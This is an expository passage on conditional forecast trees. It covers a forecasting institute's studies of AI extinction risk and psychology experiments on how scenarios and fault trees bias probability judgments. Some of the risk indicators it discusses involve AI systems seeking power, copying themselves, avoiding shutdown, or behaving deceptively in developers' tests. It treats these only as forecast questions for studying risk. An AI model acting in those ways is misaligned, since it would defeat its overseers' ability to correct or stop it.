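Levanon's condition matters more than it might seem. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports results from around the start of December 2026 from the regular survey of macroeconomists by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School. Respondents expected growth to continue, and their most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. They thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. None of the three scenarios is about spending. Investors could lose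 confidence in AI companies while capabilities advanced rapidly, or keep paying for data centres while progress slowed. A forecaster who took this risk seriously would therefore need another layer in the tree.

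## Choosing the branches: the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk

The surveyed economists received three ready-made scenarios. For most questions no scenarios exist, so a forecaster must first decide which future events to use as branches. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure for choosing them between May 2022 and October 2023. They applied it to an extreme case, the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. An event qualified as a branch if learning whether it had happened would change a forecaster's estimate of that probability.

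### From an interview to a branch

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or its risks and three superforecasters. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. The median expert in an earlier tournament run by the institute had said 3%, so this group was unusually worried. Each interview lasted about an hour and went roughly as follows:

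1. The interviewer explained what a conditional tree is and asked for the probability of extinction by 2100.
2. The expert brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, that had at least a 10% chance and would raise that probability a lot. If the expert already thought extinction very likely, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower it.
3. The expert chose the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened.
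4. They repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070, to trace a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most informative questions. Even so, experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones. The interviewers didn't ask how likely the chosen event was, and later wished they had.

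A team of question writers then turned the experts' ideas into questions with dates and resolution rules. For example, one expert imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, as a blacklist does, followed by an inadequate response. The writers turned this into a question that would resolve "yes" if any of five conditions were met by 2030. In one, AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's people from all or much of their money for a year. In another, they stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. The writers dropped the inadequate response from the question. They also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions with a nearly certain answer, because forecasters learn very little from them.

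The rewritten event therefore often differed from the one the expert had in mind, so the expert's conditional forecast no longer applied. McCaslin and colleagues needed new forecasts for the questions as written.

### Pruning 75 questions

The interviews yielded 75 questions. Careful forecasts on all of them, at 20 minutes each, would have taken 25 hours per person, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. Five of the researchers' colleagues, who knew the worried experts well, guessed which questions those experts would find informative.

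This screening was unreliable. In the quick round, every superforecaster's answers implied that a question about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI) had no value, but it came second among their 2030 questions after longer thought. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues kept two questions picked at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. One of these, about AI systems that buy goods on their own, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. They also dropped the question that eventually scored highest with the superforecasters, and restored it only in a later survey. They probably dropped it because they ranked questions by median score, and a single forecaster accounted for most of this question's score. Some of the 62 questions that never got a careful forecast may well be better than the 13 that did.

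In the main survey, the superforecasters gave the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, which left only four to six experts per question. Nobody had to forecast extinction if the event did *not* happen, because the other answers determine it. With U for extinction and C for the event,

P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

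Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1% and thinks an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise it to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the probability must fall to (1 − 0.1 × 5) / 0.9, or about 0.56%.

The survey software asked people to revise their answers if the result was negative. For example, someone who puts extinction at 1% can't also say that an event with a 30% chance would raise it to 5%, because the event and extinction would then have a 1.5% chance of happening together. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often made this mistake at first. But calculating the missing branch rather than asking for it also removes a check. A forecaster asked directly about a world without the event might have said 0.9% instead of the calculated 0.56%, which would have shown that her answers conflicted.

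### Measuring how informative a question is

McCaslin and colleagues score a question by its *value of information*, which measures how far the answer would move a forecaster on average. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the probability of extinction moves from p to q, the divergence is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

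The value of information is the average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

They then divide by the highest possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen:

maximum = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

In the example, the divergence is 0.0413 for the move from 1% to 5% and 0.0012 for the move from 1% to 0.56%. The value of information is 0.1 × 0.0413 + 0.9 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.0052. The maximum for a forecaster at 1% is 0.0560, so the question provides 9.3% of what she could learn. The table compares this event with two others.

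| Event | Probability of event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| Likely, with a small effect on the forecast | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.36% |
| Very unlikely, with a huge effect | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |

The example is about 26 times as informative as the coin-toss event, even though the coin-toss event is five times as likely. It is also more informative than the event that would raise the forecast to 50%, because that event will almost certainly not happen and its absence would provide almost no information.

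Dividing by the maximum lets us compare people with very different starting points. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% can't give a 10% chance to any event that would raise it above 1%, so her possible movements are small in absolute terms however open-minded she is.

The score depends entirely on what a forecaster expects to learn, and she could be wrong about that. It also takes no account of decisions, so a question could score highly even if nobody would act differently on the answer.

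### Which questions scored best

On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives each group's average probability for seven of the events, with the average share of the maximum in brackets.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the global response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% (6.34%) | not asked |
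| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% (3.55%) | 37% (1.26%) |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% (1.68%) | 17% (0.64%) |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 38% (1.59%) | 54% (3.00%) |
| Experts think a pathogen that could cause extinction will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% (1.37%) | 25% (0.18%) |
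| Heavy spending on AI, great difficulty in aligning it and little political attention to safety | 2070 | 38% (0.54%) | 19% (10.19%) |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 34% (0.37%) | 46% (14.71%) |

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers intend. The experts found questions about alignment especially informative, while the superforecasters gave more weight to visible harm. The experts also found the later questions much more informative (5.9% of the maximum on average) than those for 2030 (0.63%). The events that would most change worried experts' minds are therefore decades away, which limits their use as early warning.

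These rankings are fragile. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, for a score of 25%. The other seven superforecasters' scores on that question average about 0.5%. The top question also ranks first because of one person. None of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant.

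The last event in the table shows how a poorly defined branch can combine two different scenarios. It would raise the experts' estimate of the risk by half on average but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned, highly capable AI to mean that there was no highly capable AI at all, which would be reassuring. Separate branches for "no highly capable AI" and "highly capable but unaligned AI" would have shown whether the groups disagreed.

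McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Manifold, where people trade with play money. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Questions about AI playing chess or making films scored close to zero for informativeness.

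The ratio of nine probably overstates what the interviews contributed. It would fall to roughly six without the one extreme answer about people losing access to money or votes. McCaslin and colleagues also chose most of their own questions for their scores in the quick round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. A fairer comparison would have put all 265 platform questions they collected through the same screening. Still, people who write or choose questions for a forecasting site mostly aren't looking for warning signs of extinction, so it would be surprising if a deliberate search did no better.

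### Putting the events in layers

Events in separate conditional forecasts can happen together, so they can't serve as the branches of a tree. In early 2024, McCaslin and colleagues took four high-scoring events (mass deaths, exclusion from money or votes, power-seeking and cheap pathogens) and asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of these events happening or not happening. Exactly one combination must occur, so the combinations work as branches. Seven people gave the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The spreadsheet then showed them the overall forecast their answers implied.

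The superforecasters' average risk estimate would be 10.7 times their overall forecast if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. In the earlier survey, the same four events had raised the risk by average factors of about 23, 13, 2.4 and 1.9. Multiplying those gives a factor of more than a thousand, which would push the probability of extinction above 100%. Extreme respondents raised the earlier averages a lot, but multiplying would be wrong even without them, because someone who has already seen AI kill a million people learns less from hearing that it also seeks power.

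The overall forecast had meanwhile risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. McCaslin and colleagues attribute this to two superforecasters who had changed their minds since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They suggest that recent events or the exercise itself might have prompted the changes. But those revisions add only 0.5 points to an average of seven people, and the loss of the eighth respondent could add at most about 0.04 points. The rest of the rise probably comes from the aggregation. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the combinations and the conditional risks separately and then multiplied them, which doesn't generally give the average of the forecasters' own overall probabilities. A set of survey medians can likewise imply a forecast that the respondents didn't make.

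### Looking for events that would bring two camps together

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a related study as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The final question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

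The typical worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the typical sceptic spent 80. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some participants attributed their changes to outside events, such as governments paying more attention to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

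Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, events that would change somebody's mind if they happened. The researchers collected quick forecasts on 33 and detailed ones on four. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one worried participant and one sceptic, learning the answer would narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

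At least half the participants in each group had a question worth 5% to 10% of the maximum to them personally. For a worried participant with a forecast of 25%, that question could be about an event with a 20% chance that would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. But the two groups mostly had different questions. The worried group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of power-seeking.

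The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would settle much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. A more precise reason is that if two people assign an event the same probability, learning whether it happened won't narrow the gap between them on average. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give an event a 60% chance. If the event would raise their estimates to 30% and 1.5%, its absence must lower them to 5% and 0.25%. The gap will be either 28.5 or 4.75 points, so the expected gap is 0.6 × 28.5 + 0.4 × 4.75 = 19 points, the same as at the start.

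The two can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is. If the sceptic gives it only a 20% chance and would move to 4% if it happened, the gap will be 26 points if it happens and 4.75 if it doesn't. At a compromise probability of 40%, the expected gap is 13.25 points. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this expected fall in disagreement with the *value of discrimination*, which is also based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and has the same limitation. In the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about AI in the near term while disagreeing about extinction, so questions for 2030 were always likely to leave most of the gap in place.

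Part of the disagreement is about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the worried group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The two groups therefore look much further apart on a final question with a deadline of 2100.

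The wording of an event can also reverse its effect on a forecast. An early disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also lead people to make AI safer. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts in the first study thought that a "warning shot", in which AI shut people out of money or votes, would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments into action. The institute answered that very few experts had forecast on it. It added that in the adversarial collaboration, a series of escalating warning shots involving deaths or heavy damage would have lowered the worried group's forecast, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

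### Scoring a forecast whose condition may never occur

None of these measures can show whether the conditional forecasts are accurate. Researchers normally measure accuracy by comparing a probability with what happened. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of extinction *given* an event can be scored only if that event occurs.

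If a forecast's condition has a 10% chance of being met, researchers can score the forecast about one time in ten. Telling a true risk of 5% from one of 1% takes something like a hundred comparable cases, so they would need about a thousand such questions. In the superforecasters' tree, fifteen of the sixteen conditional forecasts will be void whatever happens. A forecaster who expects this has little reason to work hard on unlikely branches, even if those matter most. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test, because extinction can't happen a hundred times and the deadline is 2100.

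A researcher can avoid void forecasts by scoring a whole tree at once. Each forecaster gives a probability for every combination of branch and outcome, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the combination that occurred. This equals the logarithm of the probability she gave the branch plus the logarithm of the probability she gave the outcome conditional on that branch. Every forecaster gets a score, but the conditional forecasts on the other branches remain untested.

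*Conditional pairs* are simpler. Forecasters give the probability of an outcome if an event happens and again if it doesn't, so one of the two forecasts always applies. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on the institute's study, has pairs linking extinction to four of the indicator events, along with separate questions about extinction and about each event. This allows the coherence check that the original survey lacked, although a discrepancy might only reflect different people answering different questions. The series stays open until July 2100.

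In a *conditional market*, people bet on an outcome and get their stakes back if the condition isn't met. The price estimates the conditional probability, and traders who know more can profit by correcting it. But few people want to tie up money in a bet that will probably end in a refund. Traders can instead buy two contracts, one that pays $1 if the condition is met and the outcome happens, and another that pays $1 if the condition is met. With the figures from the earlier example, these should cost 0.5 cents and 10 cents, which implies a conditional probability of 5%. Overpricing the first contract by half a cent would double that to 10%, so the method works badly for rare outcomes.

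Markets are especially poorly suited to forecasting extinction by 2100. At an interest rate of 3%, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth about 11 cents in 2026, and nobody would be alive to collect a winning bet on extinction. A conditional price is also an estimate of what to expect on *learning* that the condition holds. Using it to decide whether to bring the condition about raises the same ambiguity as the forecast about a central bank's rate rise.

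McCaslin and colleagues propose a more modest test. Once the 2030 questions resolve, they could ask the same forecasters for new probabilities of extinction and see whether those moved as predicted. This would test how well people can predict changes in their own views, but not whether the new probabilities were right. That ability matters if a government wants to agree in advance on what would count as a warning.

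### What had been resolved by late 2026

None of the 13 interview questions with careful forecasts had reached its deadline by late 2026. Five of the original 75 questions had dates in 2026 or 2027, but none of those five advanced beyond the one-minute round.

A question can resolve "yes" before its deadline, however, and one may already have done so. The short description of the question on deceptive AI refers to a costly incident, but the full rules also accept a public report by a top AI company that one of its leading models behaved deceptively. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such findings from tests of their own models. If behaviour in a test counts, the event has happened, though it is much milder than the "warning shot" in the question's title. The superforecasters had given a "yes" a 32% chance, and the experts 66%. Anyone applying their conditional forecasts now would need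 to know whether they had read the full rules.

The earlier tournament, which supplied most of the sceptics, provides more evidence about near-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in 2025.

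Participants in the adversarial collaboration had said that many kinds of progress in AI capabilities would hardly change their views on catastrophe. If the sceptics meant that, they can consistently admit that they were wrong about the mathematics and still keep their forecast of catastrophe well below 1%.

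## Experiments on whether trees and scenarios improve judgment

Nobody will know for decades whether the forecasts of AI risk were accurate. In quicker experiments, psychologists have studied how people's probabilities change when an experimenter splits a question into parts, adds detail to it, or requires the parts' probabilities to sum to one. A few of these experiments measure accuracy, but most measure coherence, because a researcher can show that two answers contradict each other without knowing which is right.

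### A fault tree with missing branches

Engineers use a fault tree to lay out the ways a system can fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. Students looked at a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

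Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities, so any failure that belonged to a missing branch should have gone under "all other problems". They later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of the missing branches' probability that turned up under "other".

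| Group and missing branches | People | "Other" with full tree | "Other" should become | "Other" became | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The students in the first row answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. Scaling up the full-tree answers for the four remaining branches to total 100% gives 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for the engine and 12.8% for everything else. The students' actual averages were 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%.

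Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics accounted for two and a half times as much of the missing probability as students who saw the same pruned tree. But the mechanics still missed more than half of it, and the groups were small, with only 16 mechanics and 13 people in the comparison group that saw the full tree.

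The "should become" column comes from other people's answers, not repair records. If the people with the full tree also underrated "other", the true error is larger than the table shows. A second study found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failure less likely overall, so a missing branch can distort the total as well as the shares.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three possible reasons for the neglect. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which causes belong under which heading (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on the reason. A forecaster who can't think of other causes needs a prompt or a colleague, while one who trusts the diagram needs a warning about where it came from.

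### Why splitting an event makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the theory in two formulas. Each description A has a *support* s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

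P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If an event H consists of two separate possibilities H₁ and H₂, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Naming the parts therefore tends to increase support, and judging each part separately tends to increase it further.

Suppose that, for the forecaster who gave an oil disruption a one-in-four chance, "a serious disruption" has a support of 1 and "no serious disruption" has a support of 3. A colleague could change her probability without telling her anything new about the oil market. Asking her about "a war in the Gulf, an attack on a pipeline or a cut by exporters" might raise the support for a disruption to 1.7, and her probability to 1.7/4.7, or 36%. Listing reasons why supply might hold up could instead raise the support for "no serious disruption" to 4, and lower her probability to 1/5, or 20%.

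All three versions are coherent, since 25%, 36% and 20% each total 100% with the remainder. Tversky and Koehler found that judged probabilities add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities. A tree of two-way splits will therefore tend to pass the sum check even if the wording has raised or lowered a branch probability.

When people judge three or more possibilities one at a time, their probabilities usually add up to more than 100%. Suppose four branches have equal support, and a forecaster compares each one with "anything else". If she gives the other three their full combined support, each branch gets 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If she gives them only half of it, each branch gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the total is 160%.

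Koehler and colleagues asked 115 students and staff at Stanford to judge the majors of college students who had each taken a certain course. Participants were told that each student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and they gave the probability of one major at a time. Only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that summed to 100% or less. The researchers had made the contradiction hard to spot by mixing up the questions and changing the students' names, so the result shows how people judge branches in isolation. A forecaster who sees all her branches on one page is more likely to notice that their probabilities sum to more than 100%. But Koehler and colleagues cite other studies that found the same pattern in physicians and options traders judging matters in their own fields.

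The excess also depended on the evidence. It was larger when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suit a social scientist, than when it was French literature or physics. Koehler and colleagues found that people neglect the alternatives more when the branch they are judging has strong support, so evidence that suits every branch can raise the total. It should leave the probabilities about where they were, because the branches compete with one another. In the four-branch example, a forecaster might give the alternatives 75% of their support when each branch has a support of 1, but only 50% when each has a support of 2. Her total would rise from about 123% to 160%. This suggests that totals will be most excessive in eventful times, when there is vivid evidence for every scenario and institutions publish the most scenarios.

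Naming the parts of an event does not always raise its judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested the idea that people already interpret a general description narrowly, in terms of its typical instances. They compared general descriptions with ones that named particular instances, and varied how typical those instances were. Their results contradicted the theory's prediction about unpacking. If people do interpret descriptions this way, reminding a forecaster that an oil disruption might involve a war in the Gulf adds little, because she already had war in mind. The effect of a branch would then depend on what it brings to mind that she had not considered.

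### Detailed stories

A scenario usually joins several events into a story, and the whole story can never be more probable than any one of those events. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often judge it more probable anyway, an error they called the *conjunction fallacy*. In their best-known problem, they described a woman, Linda, whose personality suited a feminist but not a bank teller. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more likely that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

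Some people might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", so Tversky and Kahneman gave 75 students a version that described her as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller. Doctors made the same error in their own field. When 103 hospital doctors ranked possible symptoms, they put a combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical one alone in 91% of cases on average.

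The most relevant test took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability of an outcome in 1983, and others the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman had asked 245 undergraduates similar questions in April. The table gives the geometric means of the answers.

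| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Respondents | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (in California in the longer version) | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

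One group of forecasters judged an invasion and a suspension together to be more than three times as likely as another group judged a suspension for any reason. No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The answer scale was also coarse, with 0.1% and 0.5% as neighbouring options, so the typical difference was about one step. Still, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

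It is harder to say which group was wrong. The longer version may have persuaded people because it told a good story, so that 0.47% was too high. Or people who saw the shorter version may have failed to think of an invasion, just as the students failed to think of faulty ignitions, so that 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both kinds of error. They suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. If so, the added cause raises estimates partly by reminding people of a way the outcome could happen, and a forecaster who then raised her estimate for the outcome alone would have benefited from the scenario.

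#### Confusing a conditional with a joint probability

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are together. The conditional probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the joint probability. In the inflation tree, the probability that the central bank holds rates given a disruption is 40%, while the probability that a disruption occurs and the bank holds them is 10%. Someone who has just thought hard about the first number may estimate the second at about 20%.

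They tested this by asking students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question, though the second percentage can't exceed the first. Those students' answers to the second question averaged 45%. A separate group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, averaged 59%. So the students who made the mistake hadn't simply answered this conditional question, though it may have influenced them.

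This problem also produced the best evidence in favour of trees, because small changes to the questions made the errors much rarer.

| What the students estimated | Students | Gave the impossible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, as above | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating what share of the men were over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, including the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

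Asking for the share of men over 55 is the same as asking for the probability of a branch before considering what follows it. A forecaster who has written down 25% for a disruption is unlikely to give 30% to a disruption followed by a rate rise. It also seems to help to imagine 100 possible next years and count how many contain a disruption. These students had no training in statistics and the questions were about proportions of real people, so the improvement might be smaller for a one-off event. The students' answers became more coherent, but nobody checked them against a real survey.

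Even without such errors, Tversky and Kahneman point out, scenarios lead people to overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, compared with one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. If a plan has seven independent steps and each has a 90% chance of going well, the whole plan has a 48% chance of success. Failure is therefore slightly more likely, even though no single story about how the plan might fail sounds probable.

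### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on people who forecast politics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on almost 20 years of predictions by experts, who typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. For each question, the experts divided the probability among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they did barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

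Good and bad forecasters differed in their style of thinking. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and people who combine many small, sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes". Foxes made more accurate forecasts and were readier to change their minds. After surprising events, foxes shifted their beliefs about 59% as much as probability theory prescribes, while hedgehogs shifted theirs 19% as much.

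If hedgehogs do badly because they ignore alternatives, considering more scenarios should help them. Tetlock tested this with several questions, including whether Canada would break up around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence. The experts' probabilities for the simple outcomes added up to 1.0. They then considered many narrower scenarios, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony between the two sides. Their probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09.

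Tetlock then had the experts adjust their probabilities to add up to one. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that hedgehogs tended to return to the forecasts they had made before the exercise. Foxes tended to move toward the relative probabilities they had given the scenarios. Collins reports that this left foxes no more accurate than hedgehogs, while LeCompte describes the evidence of harm to accuracy as limited. The finding that the experts' probabilities didn't add up to one is firmer than the finding that accuracy fell, because measuring accuracy well takes many resolved questions.

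The exercise therefore did little for the closed-minded experts it should have helped, and it made the open-minded ones' judgment worse. LeCompte adds that experts inflated probabilities more than well-informed amateurs did, and that the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for the status quo and grew with the detail in a scenario. Someone who knows a subject well can presumably find evidence for almost any story about it. Something similar may have happened to the two superforecasters whose estimates of extinction risk quadrupled.

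Scenarios did help reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to remember old forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. When Tetlock's experts imagined other ways past events might have gone, their recollections moved part of the way back toward their actual predictions. This makes scenarios more promising for learning from past forecasts, although imagining alternative histories also produced probabilities that summed to well over one.

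### Why a correct sum didn't rescue the forecasts

Adjusting the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive branches so that they sum to 1 can be shown to make them more accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives three such branches probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 1.5. She subtracts a third of the excess from each and gets 0.733, 0.133 and 0.133. If the first branch occurs, her total squared error falls from 0.190 to 0.107.

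It would have fallen by the same amount whichever branch had occurred. With n branches whose probabilities sum to S, the errors always sum to S − 1, because exactly one branch scores 1 and the others score 0. Subtracting the average error from each forecast therefore reduces the total squared error by

(S − 1)² / n

If the subtraction makes a probability negative, the forecaster can set it to zero and spread the remaining correction over the others, and the total error still falls. People often scale every probability down by the same proportion instead, but this can increase the error. In the example, scaling gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the error rises to 0.240 if the first branch occurs.

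However, the guarantee only compares the corrected branches with the uncorrected ones, not with the forecast the expert made before drawing the tree. An expert might start with a 20% chance that Canada will break up. She then considers four routes to a break-up and gives each 15%, but leaves "Canada stays together" as a single branch at 80%, so the total is 140%. Scaling all five branches down proportionally puts the chance of a break-up at 43%, and subtracting the same amount from each puts it at 28%. Both corrections make the branches coherent, but Canada stayed together, so both are less accurate than her original 20%.

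If Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have improved her forecast. So whether elaborating a scenario does harm depends on whether the forecaster had already overrated or underrated its probability. According to LeCompte, Tetlock's experts generally gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. Scenarios of change would have made that error worse. A group that had overlooked a real danger, such as the students whose tree had no ignition branch, would have needed to give that danger more probability.

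This limits what the checks on the economists' AI forecasts could achieve. An economist who has just read a vivid description of rapid AI progress can assign that scenario too high a probability and still pass every check.

### Training and overconfident ranges

Short training in forecasting seems to work. The Good Judgment Project, the later research programme that identified the first superforecasters, gave participants less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare exception to the weak record of attempts to train people out of their biases. The scenario training taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add to 100%, examine their assumptions, look for the forces driving events, and consider best and worst cases. Because these were all taught together, it is hard to know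 how much the rule about sums contributed. But the result suggests that scenarios need not harm judgment when people learn to check them.

Supporters of scenarios also hope scenarios will widen forecast ranges, which are usually too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

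A tree can reduce the effect of some of this overconfidence on the overall range. In the inflation tree, adding an error of 0.5 points at each leaf gives an overall standard deviation of about 0.87. If an overconfident forecaster puts that error at 0.25, the overall figure falls to 0.76, which is only 13% too low, because most of the spread comes from differences between the branches. A forecaster who estimated the total uncertainty directly and made it half as large as it should be would be 50% too low.

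But the protection depends on giving the unwelcome branch enough probability. If the forecaster also gives a disruption a 5% chance when she should give it 25%, the standard deviation falls to about 0.45, half of what it should be. The fault-tree experiment suggests that the same error will occur, and probably be larger, if the dangerous state is lumped into a branch called "everything else".

### How to build the branches

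Checking the sum takes little effort and good evidence supports it, but a correct total does not guarantee a good forecast. Describing one branch in vivid detail while leaving the others as short labels is riskier. Many people naturally write scenarios this way, since a war makes a better story than a year of uninterrupted oil supply.

The simplest precaution here is the independent unconditional forecast that the coherence checks already require. If the tree later implies a much higher probability of a break-up or a disruption, the forecaster can ask what she learned in between. Realizing that she hadn't thought about pipelines is a good reason to change her forecast. If she can't name anything new, the increase probably came from the wording, and she should move back toward her first answer, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did.

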